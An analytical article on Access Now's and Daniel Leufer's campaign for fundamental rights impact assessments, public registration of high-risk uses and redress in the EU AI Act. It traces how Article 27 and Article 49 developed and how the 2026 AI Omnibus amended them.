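# Daniel Leufer and Access Now on fundamental rights impact assessments, transparency and redress in the EU AI Act

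## What Leufer and Access Now asked for, and why

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, imposes duties on a longer list of uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other AI almost unregulated. While the EU institutions were negotiating it, civil society organisations argued that the draft put too little responsibility on the public bodies and companies that use AI on people, and gave those people no way to find out or object. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, helped lead that campaign, and Daniel Leufer led its work on the Act.

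Leufer has a PhD in philosophy from KU Leuven and works in Access Now's Brussels office, where he is Senior Policy Analyst and Emerging Technologies Policy Lead, according to the organisation's staff page *Daniel Leufer*. Fanny Hidvegi, then Access Now's policy and advocacy director, told the European AI Fund in *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now* that the organisation was lucky to have the AI Act "in Daniel Leufer's hands". He did not necessarily write everything the office produced. Access Now's *submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early and detailed statement of the demands, lists him as the contact but names no author, and the campaign's joint statements carry the names of organisations. He has given interviews and has published three pieces under his own name. He wrote *The EU should regulate AI on the basis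 of rights, not risks* (2021) with Hidvegi and Estelle Massé, a colleague, and the law review article *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024) with Hidvegi. He wrote the opinion piece *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission's Omnibus* (2025) alone.

### Providers and users in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for the law on 21 April 2021. For the systems that matter here, Leufer describes a two-step test. Is the thing an AI system as the law defines one? If so, does its intended purpose match a use listed in Annex III? Two yeses made it high-risk. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, summarises the areas on the list in the final law: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law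 enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. (AI inside regulated products such as medical devices reaches the high-risk class by another route.)

A high-risk system could go on sale once somebody had met a set of requirements and put it through a conformity assessment. That somebody was the provider: the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The organisation that then uses the system under its own authority was the "user" in the proposal. The final law calls it the deployer. Four cases help to keep the roles apart:

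- a municipal welfare office scores benefit claims to decide which ones to question or refuse;
- a private employer screens CVs with a tool that ranks applicants;
- a bank scores people who apply for credit;
- a border authority assesses travellers before it lets them in.

All four organisations are deployers, and their uses fall within areas of Annex III. The provider is usually a software firm that the claimants, applicants and travellers have never heard of, but a bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer.

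Article 29 of the proposal did give users some duties. As Access Now listed them, a user had to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- make sure, where relevant, that the data it fed in suited the system's intended purpose;
- tell the provider or distributor, and suspend use, if it saw a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a serious incident or a malfunction;
- keep the automatic logs under its control;
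- use the provider's information when it carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the assessment that EU data protection law already demands before risky processing of personal data.

These duties amount roughly to operating the system according to its manual. None of them requires the welfare office to work out beforehand how its scoring will affect claimants. The DPIA comes closest, but the proposal only referred to that duty and did not create it. Where data protection law required no DPIA, a user could buy and use a high-risk system without doing any impact assessment.

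Access Now objected that harm depends on where and how an organisation uses a system, which a provider cannot fully foresee. In the welfare office example, the software firm can measure how often its score was wrong on past claims, but it does not know whether a high score will lead to a caseworker's review or a stopped payment, how many caseworkers the town employs, or how long an appeal takes there. The office knows these things or could find them out, but the proposal did not require it to find out. Access Now quoted a joint opinion in which the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board had already made much the same point, that the provider's first risk assessment will be more general than one the user could make.

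The strength of this premise varies with the case. Credit scoring is a fairly standard product with a narrow purpose, and a provider who knows banks can anticipate a good deal. The proposal also required providers to identify the foreseeable risks of their systems, so it did not ignore use altogether. But even with credit scoring, the bank picks the cut-off score and decides whether a human reviews the refusals. The premise therefore seems to support adding a second assessment, made by the deployer, but not asking less of providers. Access Now took it that way, and also suggested strengthening providers' duties.

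The same premise supports a public record of uses. The proposal included a public database of high-risk systems on the market, which Access Now considered one of its most valuable provisions. But a pupil needs to know whether her school uses a particular admissions system, and the database would show only that it is sold in Europe. This information matters even more in the public sector, because a benefit claimant cannot choose a different welfare office.

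### The demands and the coalition

Access Now and its allies wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess in advance how using it might affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 now governs these assessments. They also wanted deployers, as well as providers, to register high-risk uses in the public EU database, which Article 49 now governs. Finally, they wanted the people affected to have rights to an explanation, to complain and to obtain redress, which Articles 85 and 86 partly address.

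In The Good Robot's *The EU AI Act Part 1*, a podcast episode recorded in February 2024, Leufer described how the coalition formed. The draft affected many areas, including migration, policing and disability, and Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, feared that each organisation would lobby only on its own issue. So they worked on a common position. As an example of how this helped, he said policymakers kept telling the campaigners that autistic people needed emotion recognition software, but when the campaigners asked through the European Disability Forum, they were told this was not so. On 30 November 2021 the coalition published a joint statement drafted by ten organisations. It had 115 signatories at launch, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, and 123 later. It included all three demands,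 along with bans and many other measures. A second statement followed in July 2023, as trilogues began (the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a law's final text). Access Now's *civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* repeated the three demands in more detail and opposed a new clause that would let providers decide for themselves that a listed system was not high-risk. The coalition returned to that clause in an open letter in September 2023.

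### Rights or risks

The demands reflected a larger complaint that the Commission had chosen a risk-based law rather than a rights-based one. A risk-based law sets duties according to how dangerous the legislator expects a use to be, while a rights-based law starts from entitlements that people hold regardless of the danger. Leufer's usual example of the latter is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a person can ask a company for the data it holds on her whether or not anyone thinks the processing is dangerous.

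In February 2021, two months before the proposal appeared, Hidvegi and colleagues argued that a company can sensibly weigh its own operational risks, but that weighing them against other people's rights wrongly treats those rights as something a business may trade off. They also argued that companies would have a motive to rate their systems as low-risk, and that a dangerous system rated this way would escape scrutiny. They wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone developing or deploying AI, in any sector, would first have to show through a human rights impact assessment that it did not violate rights. They acknowledged that the GDPR mentions risk in places, for instance on data breaches, but disputed that this makes it a risk-based law, citing a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people keep their rights regardless of the level of risk.

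In the *UCLA Law Review* three years later, Leufer and Hidvegi applied the thesis to the AI Act. They argued that the EU had undermined the Act's ability to protect human rights by moving away from the GDPR's model, and that other jurisdictions were likely to copy the Act. In 2025, Leufer framed the issue more bluntly in terms of power, saying that the GDPR gives people tools to fight back, while risk-based rules tend to give discretion to those who are already powerful.

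Ebers (2024) makes a serious case for the other side in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI. He reasons that regulators have scarce resources and should focus them where the danger is greatest, and that the EU treaties require that a law impose no more burden than its aim needs. He adds that failing to use AI has drawbacks too, and complains that the AI Act never weighs benefits against risks. His other criticisms are nearly the opposite of Leufer's. For example, he objects that a tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset can fall under Annex III because of the sector it serves, and that its provider must then show it is harmless. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

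Ebers defends risk-based law, so it is significant that he concedes the point that matters most to Leufer. He writes that an activity either violates a fundamental right or does not, and that violations cannot be ranked on a smooth scale from trivial to serious. Risk analysis also measures effects on society as a whole, so it can miss an immense harm to one person. He concludes that the approach is "difficult to reconcile with the protection of fundamental rights".

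A more difficult objection for Leufer is that his model was never what he takes it to be. According to *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), the rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, finds that fundamental rights already operate within the AI Act's risk framework, as legal thresholds and triggers for procedures. If either is correct, rights-based and risk-based laws are less distinct than the campaign made them sound. The practical complaint still holds, because the 2021 proposal gave refused claimants and rejected job applicants no complaint procedure and no right to an explanation.

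This was also Access Now's practical complaint. By August 2021 it was no longer asking the Commission to start again with a different kind of law. In its submission, it called the proposal a workable framework that needed significant changes, and Hidvegi later said that the risk-based approach fell short of what the organisation had hoped for but still came with important safeguards. By demanding assessment, registration and redress, Access Now was trying to fit parts of a rights-based law into a risk-based one.

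### The law and its postponement

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to start in stages, with those for Annex III systems due on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Annex III duties as part of a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament and Council agreed the text on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start.

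The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, delays the main duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the rules that make a system high-risk, the requirements it must meet, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the deployer's impact assessment. The articles on registration, complaint and explanation are elsewhere in the Act and keep their original date. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so registration and the right to an explanation will cover few systems before then.

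The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, make clear that this exemption depends on the type and model, not the individual copy. If a firm sells the first copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged tool to an employer in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A welfare office will therefore have to bring its old software into line eventually, while an employer or a bank may never have to. A border authority will also have to comply by then, unless its tool belongs to one of the EU's large shared databases, which have their own timetable.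 The exemption does not cover systems that first reach the market after 2 December 2027, whoever uses them.

Parliament and Council argued in the recitals that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. They said that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were other guidance and the national supervisory authorities.

The coalition did not accept this. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, it asked Parliament to reject the amendments outright. The remedy for late guidance, on its view, was to produce the guidance and give the authorities proper resources, not to reopen a law before it had applied. It objected that the delay prolongs the time in which people face high-risk systems without the full safeguards, and that it rewards providers for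 rushing products out before the new deadline. (The paper puts the delay at 15 months; the dates make it 16.)

The charge about rushing looks right, given how the rule for existing systems works. The coalition could have made a stronger argument about standards. Technical standards set out how providers should build and document a system. A welfare office does not need them to ask how its scoring will affect claimants, so a shortage of standards is a weak reason to postpone deployers' duties along with providers'. It has some weight, because the office would rely on the provider's documentation for part of its answer, and that documentation is now late as well. Leufer called the delay bad but did not think it the worst of the Commission's proposals. It left the duties in place, and he was more alarmed by a plan to stop registering providers who exempt themselves from those duties.

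## Fundamental rights impact assessments by deployers

Access Now first made a modest version of this demand in August 2021, when it asked that every user of a high-risk system carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or, where data protection law did not require one, a human rights impact assessment. It expected the second kind to be needed only for systems that process no personal data. The EU's data protection authorities had written in their joint opinion that a system classed as high-risk under the AI Act should also be presumed high-risk under data protection law if it processes personal data. Access Now concluded that all such systems would need a DPIA. A welfare office using a high-risk system to score named claimants would therefore have had to do only a DPIA.

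Two years later, in their statement for the trilogues, Access Now and its allies no longer considered a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) enough. They wanted every deployer, public or private, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each deployment, to publish it, and to involve civil society and the people affected.

The coalition had already drafted the legal text. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, an undated paper that Access Now and eight other organisations drafted or supported after the November 2021 statement, laid down this procedure:

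1. The user identifies the groups of people its system is likely to affect.
2. It assesses the system in its context of use. The assessment covers the purpose, the place and duration of use, legality, likely effects on fundamental rights, particular risks to marginalised groups, effects on the environment and any other harm to the public interest. It also includes the steps the user will take to reduce the harms, and how well they are likely to work.
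3. The user notifies national authorities and others with a stake, such as equality bodies, consumer agencies, trade unions and employers' organisations, and gives them six weeks to respond. If one group faces a particular risk, the user also notifies organisations that represent it.
4. If the user cannot find adequate steps to reduce the risks, it may not use the system.
5. If it goes ahead, it publishes the results.

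A user that also had to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would do the two assessments together. The fourth step matters most because it makes use of the system depend on the outcome of the assessment, which would otherwise only be documentation. If an employer found that its CV-screening tool gave lower scores to people with career breaks, and the employer could not correct for this, it would have to stop using the tool.

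### Duplication and cost

Opponents replied that the law already covered this through the DPIA, the risk management system that Article 9 requires of providers, and the rules on reporting serious incidents. Avaaz, a campaign organisation that had signed the trilogue statement, commissioned a legal opinion on these objections from the law agency AWO. In that opinion, *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, Lawrence-Archer (2023) accepted that a DPIA and a FRIA have a similar structure. In both, an organisation describes what it plans to do, assesses the risks to people and plans measures against them. Lawrence-Archer nevertheless found gaps in the DPIA.

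The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) applies only to personal data. A police force could use anonymised crime statistics to decide where to patrol, and send still more officers to minority neighbourhoods that it already over-polices. A border agency could predict where unseaworthy boats will appear from the routes of earlier boats, and fail to send a patrol to people who are drowning. Neither would have to carry out a DPIA. Two further examples in the opinion are less useful, because the deployers would not have owed a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) either. Rail fares that rise with demand are probably not an Annex III use, and a navigation app that sends traffic through quiet streets would belong, if anywhere, under critical infrastructure, which Parliament's version of the FRIA duty exempted.

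The gap is also narrower than these examples suggest, because welfare offices, employers, banks and border authorities all process personal data when they assess individuals. Lawrence-Archer doubted that every such use would trigger a DPIA and gave the example of a tool that only schedules job interviews, but a FRIA of that tool would identify few risks to fundamental rights.

The better argument is that DPIAs in practice neglect rights other than privacy and data protection. The evidence for this is thin but consistent. The GDPR requires an assessment of risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and EU guidance accepts that these may include freedom of speech and protection from discrimination. But the French, Dutch and Irish guidance that Lawrence-Archer examined dealt mostly with privacy and data security. The Irish authority warned about disclosing data wrongly or keeping it too long,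 but did not mention discrimination by algorithms. Lawrence-Archer conceded that the neglect of other rights could not be proved, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, and relied on the client's instructions for the claim that broader ones are uncommon. Mantelero (2024), a law professor in Turin who has worked on both kinds of assessment, also found in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that DPIAs give other rights minimal attention in practice.

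On providers' risk management, the opinion gave the same answer Access Now had given in 2021, with better illustrations. The same software for predicting problem-solving skill could set a player's starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs. The opinion added that legally requiring the provider to assess every such use would be an unrealistic burden. Incident reports are an even weaker substitute, because they come after somebody has been harmed.

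Avaaz's *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* responded to the complaint about cost. It argued that deployers would only be adding to the provider's assessment, and that they could act on their findings by asking the provider for a fix or changing how they used the system. It also argued that assessments would save money by preventing lawsuits and reputational damage, and cited a group of investors with €1.55 trillion in assets that supported them. In September 2023, Avaaz polled 800 people in Spain who worked in small and medium-sized firms. About 85% agreed that the law should require all companies to do an assessment before deploying high-risk AI, and only 12.7% saw no benefit in one.

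The poll measured whether employees liked the idea and did not estimate its cost. Employees chose the benefits from a list that Avaaz supplied, and only about a third of them worked with AI at the time. Avaaz also conceded that the duty could be restricted to the highest-risk uses, such as medicine, policing, security and borders. This was much narrower than the statement it had signed, and its examples did not include private employers.

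### Parliament's Article 29a and the trilogue

Parliament had by then adopted most of the coalition's procedure as Article 29a of its negotiating text. The first two items in Parliament's list of contents, on the purpose of the system and the scope of its use, match the coalition's draft word for word. Parliament also added a description of how the deployer would organise human oversight, complaints and redress. But it softened the procedure in places, and the trilogue then removed much of what remained.

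| | Coalition's draft | Parliament's Article 29a | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | All deployers of Annex III systems | The same, except for critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems; critical infrastructure still exempt |
| When | Before each new deployment | Before first use, and again if the listed criteria are no longer met | Before first use, with updates |
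| Outside bodies | Six weeks to respond | Six weeks to respond, but optional for small and medium-sized firms | No duty to consult |
| Reducing harm | Clear steps, with their likely effect | A detailed plan | Measures for when risks materialise |
| If the deployer cannot reduce the risks | It may not use the system | It may not use the system, and must tell the provider and the authority | No express rule |

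The negotiators also dropped Parliament's separate items on marginalised groups, the environment and compliance with fundamental rights law. Mantelero attributes the narrower coverage to pressure from the Council and the Commission, and the shorter list of contents to an attempt to reduce deployers' work. He considers that attempt mistaken because a good assessment still needs the omitted items, which deployers now have to work out for themselves.

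The cuts also weakened the argument that the FRIA does not duplicate the DPIA. Lawrence-Archer had argued that Article 29a improved on the DPIA partly because it required broad consultation and forbade deployers to use a system whose risks they could not reduce. Under the GDPR, it is up to the data protection authority to step in when risks cannot be reduced. The trilogue removed both the consultation requirement and the prohibition. The final FRIA still covers all fundamental rights and applies whether or not the system uses personal data.

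### Article 27 step by step

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out a FRIA for any Annex III system they use, except those for critical infrastructure. The recitals list education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Other deployers must carry out a FRIA if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not if they use it to detect financial fraud.

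The municipal welfare office and the border authority must therefore do a FRIA because they are public bodies, and the bank must do one for its credit scoring. The private employer that screens CVs does not have to, although hiring is on the high-risk list and the provider of the CV tool must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The town hall would have to do a FRIA if it used the same tool, but the bank could use it on its own job applicants without one.

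For the rejected applicant, this is the largest loss in the trilogue compared with what the coalition wanted in 2023. But an employer who ranks named applicants would normally have to carry out a DPIA, which would have satisfied Access Now's 2021 request, so it is barely a loss by that earlier standard.

A deployer that is covered has to set out six things. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, quote the main ones. (Their summary of the article also includes the six-week consultation and the environment, which were in Parliament's draft but not in the law.) For the welfare office, the six would look roughly like this:

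- the process in which it will use the system, for example to choose which claims a caseworker examines;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, such as claimants and their children;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the system, in line with the provider's instructions;
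- the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

The office must do this before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, so the duty is lighter than the one the coalition proposed, which required a fresh assessment for each deployment. If one of the six elements changes, the office must update the information. Mantelero reads this as a duty to revise the assessment, not just correct the facts in it. For example, if the office began stopping payments automatically above a certain score, it would have to reassess the harm.

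It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The FRIA is stricter than the DPIA in this respect, since an organisation has to take a DPIA to its data protection authority only if the risk would stay high without countermeasures. Mantelero thinks notification may lead deployers to take the work more seriously. He is less happy about the information they will have. The office cannot judge the risks without knowing how the software behaves, and the Act is vague about what a provider must pass on from its own assessment of fundamental rights.

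Since the AI Omnibus, Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027.

### Listing risks and preventing harm

Amnesty International criticises the article for requiring deployers to list risks without expressly requiring them to prevent harm. Amnesty is right about the wording. Suppose the welfare office finds that its system will probably flag claimants with foreign names more often than others. It must record this risk and what it will do if the risk materialises, such as hearing complaints and correcting individual decisions. Article 27 does not expressly require it to fix the problem first or to leave the system switched off. Parliament's text contained both requirements. The GDPR is also more explicit, since a DPIA must contain the measures "envisaged to address the risks".

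Mantelero nevertheless reads the article as a duty to manage risk. His argument depends on the word "materialisation". He says a risk materialises before any harm does, when a deployer designs a use of the system that could damage people's rights. The measures in the sixth element therefore address a danger that the deployer has foreseen. He adds that it would make no sense for a law about managing risk to require a response after the harm and none before it. The deployer also has to do the assessment before using the system and cover effects that the use "may produce", which suggests prevention. Finally, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects these rights anyway, so a deployer whose assessment had no influence on how it used the system would not meet its obligations.

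The argument from the word itself is strained, because people ordinarily say that a risk has materialised when the harm has happened. If every risk materialised as soon as a deployer planned to use the system, the condition "in case" would be redundant. The drafting history also counts against him, because the negotiators removed an express duty to plan mitigation. His arguments from timing and from the Charter are much better, and a court might well accept them, particularly against a public body. But the plain words of the article would support a deployer that wanted to do the minimum.

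Enforcement is uncertain on either reading. The Act sets no specific fine for breaches of Article 27 and leaves penalties to the member states, which also decide whether and how far to fine public bodies. Mantelero points out that some countries exempted the public sector from fines under the GDPR. If member states did the same here, most of the deployers that Article 27 covers could ignore it without being fined.

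### The AI Omnibus and the DPIA

The 2024 text already required the FRIA to complement a DPIA that met some of the obligations in Article 27. According to EDRi's 2026 joint position, the amended article lets a deployer refer to or quote the relevant parts of its DPIA in the FRIA, provided that the DPIA meets the obligations in Article 27. The welfare office could copy its description of how it handles claims into the FRIA.

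The coalition accepted that this is harmless where the DPIA covers the same point. It feared that deployers would claim their DPIA covered everything and skip all or part of the FRIA. It also noted that harm can come from automation itself or from the system's design.

The condition in the amended article offers some protection, because a deployer that merely cited a minimal DPIA would fall short of Article 27. Under the GDPR, a DPIA must contain at least a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people whose data are used, and the measures planned against those risks. The DPIA need not specifically cover human oversight of an AI system, a way to complain, or people whose data the system never processes, such as a claimant's children. The market surveillance authority might miss the shortfall, however, if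 it does not read what it receives closely.

The shortcut Access Now warned about in 2026 resembles its own 2021 proposal, which would have accepted a DPIA wherever one applied and set no conditions on what the DPIA contained. The later view is better. If DPIAs are as narrow in practice as Lawrence-Archer and Mantelero believe, the 2021 proposal would have given the welfare office a sound analysis of who can open its files but perhaps no analysis of who loses their benefits.

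### The template and the method

Much now depends on a questionnaire template. Article 27 requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to produce it, including an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". In June 2026, EDRi still referred to the template as forthcoming and hoped it would clarify how the FRIA and the DPIA relate.

Mantelero is wary of the idea. A questionnaire can help a deployer describe its system and spot the rights at stake, he argues, but it cannot establish how serious the danger is in a particular place or whether a safeguard reduces it. Automating it would be worse, because automation needs uniform answers. He thinks an assessment should open with the question of whether the deployer needs AI for the task at all, and should then rate each affected right separately, with the help of experts, on a scale from low to very high:

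- Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk could suffer it.
- Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to undo it.
- Likelihood and severity together give the level of risk for that right. The deployer then chooses safeguards and rates the right again.

The ratings stay separate because good data protection cannot make up for discrimination. Mantelero faults existing tools on this and similar grounds. In the Canadian government's scoring tool, effects on fundamental rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points for impact. A model by the Alan Turing Institute for the Council of Europe counts the people affected in absolute numbers, and its lowest band covers up to 10,000 people. A health system that discriminated against all 5,000 of a country's patients with a rare disease would score in that lowest band.

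Ferrigno and colleagues propose a different method, in which the assessor works through concrete scenarios of use and asks which legal duties each might breach and which rights it might promote or damage. They present a conceptual framework and leave the formal model and algorithms to future work.

Mantelero's combination of ratings has had some testing, and he reports positive feedback from three expert meetings between 2022 and 2024. The United Nations Development Programme ran two of them, in Istanbul and Ankara. The Catalan data protection authority held the third, a workshop for university ethics committees, in Barcelona in June 2023. Participants included people from industry, data protection authorities and government bodies. Their approval is encouraging, but it is not evidence that two caseworkers in a town's welfare office would give the same system the same rating, or that the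 office would change its plans because of the rating.

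## Registering uses of high-risk AI in the EU database

As Access Now had objected, a rejected college applicant could have learned from the public database in Article 60 of the 2021 proposal that admissions software was on sale, but not whether her college used it. Regulators and campaign groups also needed to know which colleges used the software.

Access Now therefore asked that the database list both high-risk systems and each use of them, and that it include the impact assessments. Public authorities would publish theirs without redactions. Private companies would also have to submit theirs and could redact parts where necessary, but anyone could get the full version on request. This would have made the redactions nearly pointless, and a bank worried about people gaming its credit scores could fairly have objected.

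By July 2023, Access Now and its allies had expanded their demand. In their coalition's statement for the trilogues, they called for all deployers of high-risk systems to register before starting to use them, and for public-sector deployers to register every AI system. A town would have had to register a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection as well as software that scores benefit claims. The advantage was that nobody would first have had to decide whether a public body's system was high-risk, a decision that later became the weak point of the database.

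### What providers and public bodies enter

In the final law, a provider must register itself and its system before the system goes on the market or into service, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 49*. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the provider enters. Apart from contact details, the main items are:

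- the product's trade name, intended purpose and status, for example whether it is still on the market;
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works;
- the EU countries where it is available;
- the certificate, if an outside body had to issue one, and the provider's declaration that the system conforms to the law;
- the instructions for use.

Deployers have to register only if they are public authorities or EU institutions, or act on behalf of one. Before using a high-risk system, they find it in the database and register their use. They give their contact details, those of the person filling in the form, and a link to the provider's entry. They also add a summary of the findings of their fundamental rights impact assessment and, if they had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a summary of that.

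Nearly all the information about the actual use is in these two summaries, because the form has no separate field for what the deployer does with the system, when it started using it or whom the system affects. A welfare office could tell claimants a good deal by writing a careful page about its scoring, but the annex sets no minimum length, so the office could argue that two vague sentences were enough. Access Now had asked for the whole FRIA to be published, but Article 27 does not require this, so the summary is the only part of it that the AI Act entitles the public to see.

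Private deployers do not have to register their uses of high-risk AI. A recital reproduced in *Article 71*, a page on the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, would let them register voluntarily, but few are likely to do so. Access Now's point that people cannot choose a different public authority partly supports exempting private deployers. The argument is weaker for job applicants, who can apply to another employer but cannot tell whether that employer uses the same tool.

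Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the information that providers and deployers enter in the public part of the database must be user-friendly, easy to navigate and machine-readable. A journalist could, for example, download the entries and count the towns that use one firm's benefit software. Apart from the non-public section, the main exception to public access is for systems that a provider is still testing in real-world conditions. Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see those entries, unless the provider agrees to make them public.

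### Police, migration and border systems

The non-public section covers three areas of Annex III (biometrics, law enforcement and migration) when the system is used for policing, migration, asylum or border control. This depends on what the system is used for, not on which organisation uses it, so a police force that uses AI to rank job applicants registers this publicly, because hiring is a different area of the annex.

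Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise AI in these fields can read the non-public entries, which are also shorter. The provider leaves out the description of the data and the operating logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The deployer leaves out both summaries. The supervising authority should still learn the results of the FRIA, since Article 27 requires the deployer to report them, but the public receives no information.

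Secrecy is easy to justify for some of these systems. If a border authority published which details of a journey raise a traveller's risk score, smugglers would change those details. The Act also defines "sensitive operational data" as police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

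Amnesty International opposed any exemption and helped draft the July 2023 statement, which called for public transparency about "what, when and how public actors deploy high-risk AI" in law enforcement and migration control. The statement argued that public oversight matters most in these fields, because surveillance there disproportionately targets people who are already marginalised and the risk of harm is even greater than elsewhere.

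Amnesty's argument seems stronger, at least against the current rule. Someone trying to evade a system would benefit most from knowing what data it uses and how it works, and providers do not enter that information even in the non-public section. The hidden entries mostly give the product's name, the firm behind it, its general purpose and the authority using it. A smuggler gains little from knowing that a country's border police have bought risk-assessment software. Some entries would reveal more, such as a capability nobody suspected investigators had, but the law could have let authorities withhold individual entries and give reasons. Intelligence services do not need the exemption, because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

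### The four cases

| | Provider's entry | Deployer's entry | What the affected person can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal welfare office | Public | Public, with both summaries | That the office uses the system, and the main findings on its risks |
| Private employer | Public | None | That the CV tool is on the market |
| Bank | Public | None | That the scoring system is on the market |
| Border authority | Non-public | Non-public, without the summaries | Nothing |

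The bank has to carry out a FRIA of its credit scoring, but because it does not register, its customers will not see even a summary. The exception is a bank that builds its own scoring system. That bank is the provider, and a provider must register a system it puts into service for its own use, so the bank's name appears in the public database. A refused borrower can therefore find out from the database that the bank uses a scoring system only if the bank built it, even though a bought system could also have led to the refusal.

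Access Now's college applicant gets her answer if the college is a public authority or acts on behalf of one, but at a private college she is no better off than under the 2021 proposal.

### Providers that exempt themselves

All of this assumes that the provider accepts that its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) allows it to conclude that a system used in an Annex III area poses no significant risk of harm, if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

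- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that sorts incoming benefit claims by type would probably qualify for the exemption, but software that scores the claimants should not, because scoring people on their personal data is normally profiling. No authority has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider documents its own assessment and, under Article 49(2), registers the system as exempt.

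If the provider of the scoring software wrongly exempts it, the requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply, and the welfare office does not have to conduct a FRIA and does not register its use. The provider's entry in the database is then the only public record of the system.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete Article 49(2), the plan that alarmed Leufer more than the delay did. In its published answers about the proposal, it said the aim was to reduce the registration burden for systems that work in high-risk areas but perform tasks "not considered high-risk". This assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the critics doubted. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society and some legislators saw a possible enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

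On 10 February 2026 about 60 organisations and individuals answered in an open letter, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*. Leufer did not sign by name. The signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC, trade union bodies and Norway's equality ombud. They predicted three consequences:

- Market surveillance authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves. If one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six, nobody would notice.
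- Providers could opt out unseen and undercut competitors who followed the rules.
- The public would not know which providers had exempted themselves, so affected people could not challenge an exemption.

They then discussed how much companies would save by not registering. The Commission's own staff had estimated that registration would take no more than 2.5 working hours on average, because the provider already has the information, and would cost each company €100.

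That figure is hard to dispute because it came from the institution proposing the deletion. It is an average, and a firm with many exempt products would pay more, but even ten times as much would hardly hold back a software company. The point about competition is more speculative because it depends on how many providers would abuse the exemption. Nobody knows that yet, though it would be much harder to find out without registration. The signatories might also have acknowledged that authorities could still have demanded a provider's written assessment. EDRi and its allies addressed this in their June 2026 paper, pointing out that an authority has little reason to ask for the assessment if it does not know that a company has exempted itself.

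Parliament and Council both put the duty back in their negotiating positions, but with fewer details to enter. In a letter of 15 April 2026, EDRi, Access Now and about 40 organisations in all welcomed the first change and objected to the second, since providers had the missing information readily available. They asked for the original requirements in full and did not get them. The AI Omnibus deletes two fields from the entry for exempt systems, in Section B of Annex VIII:

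- point 7, a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers the system not to be high-risk;
- point 9, the member states in which the system is on the market or in service.

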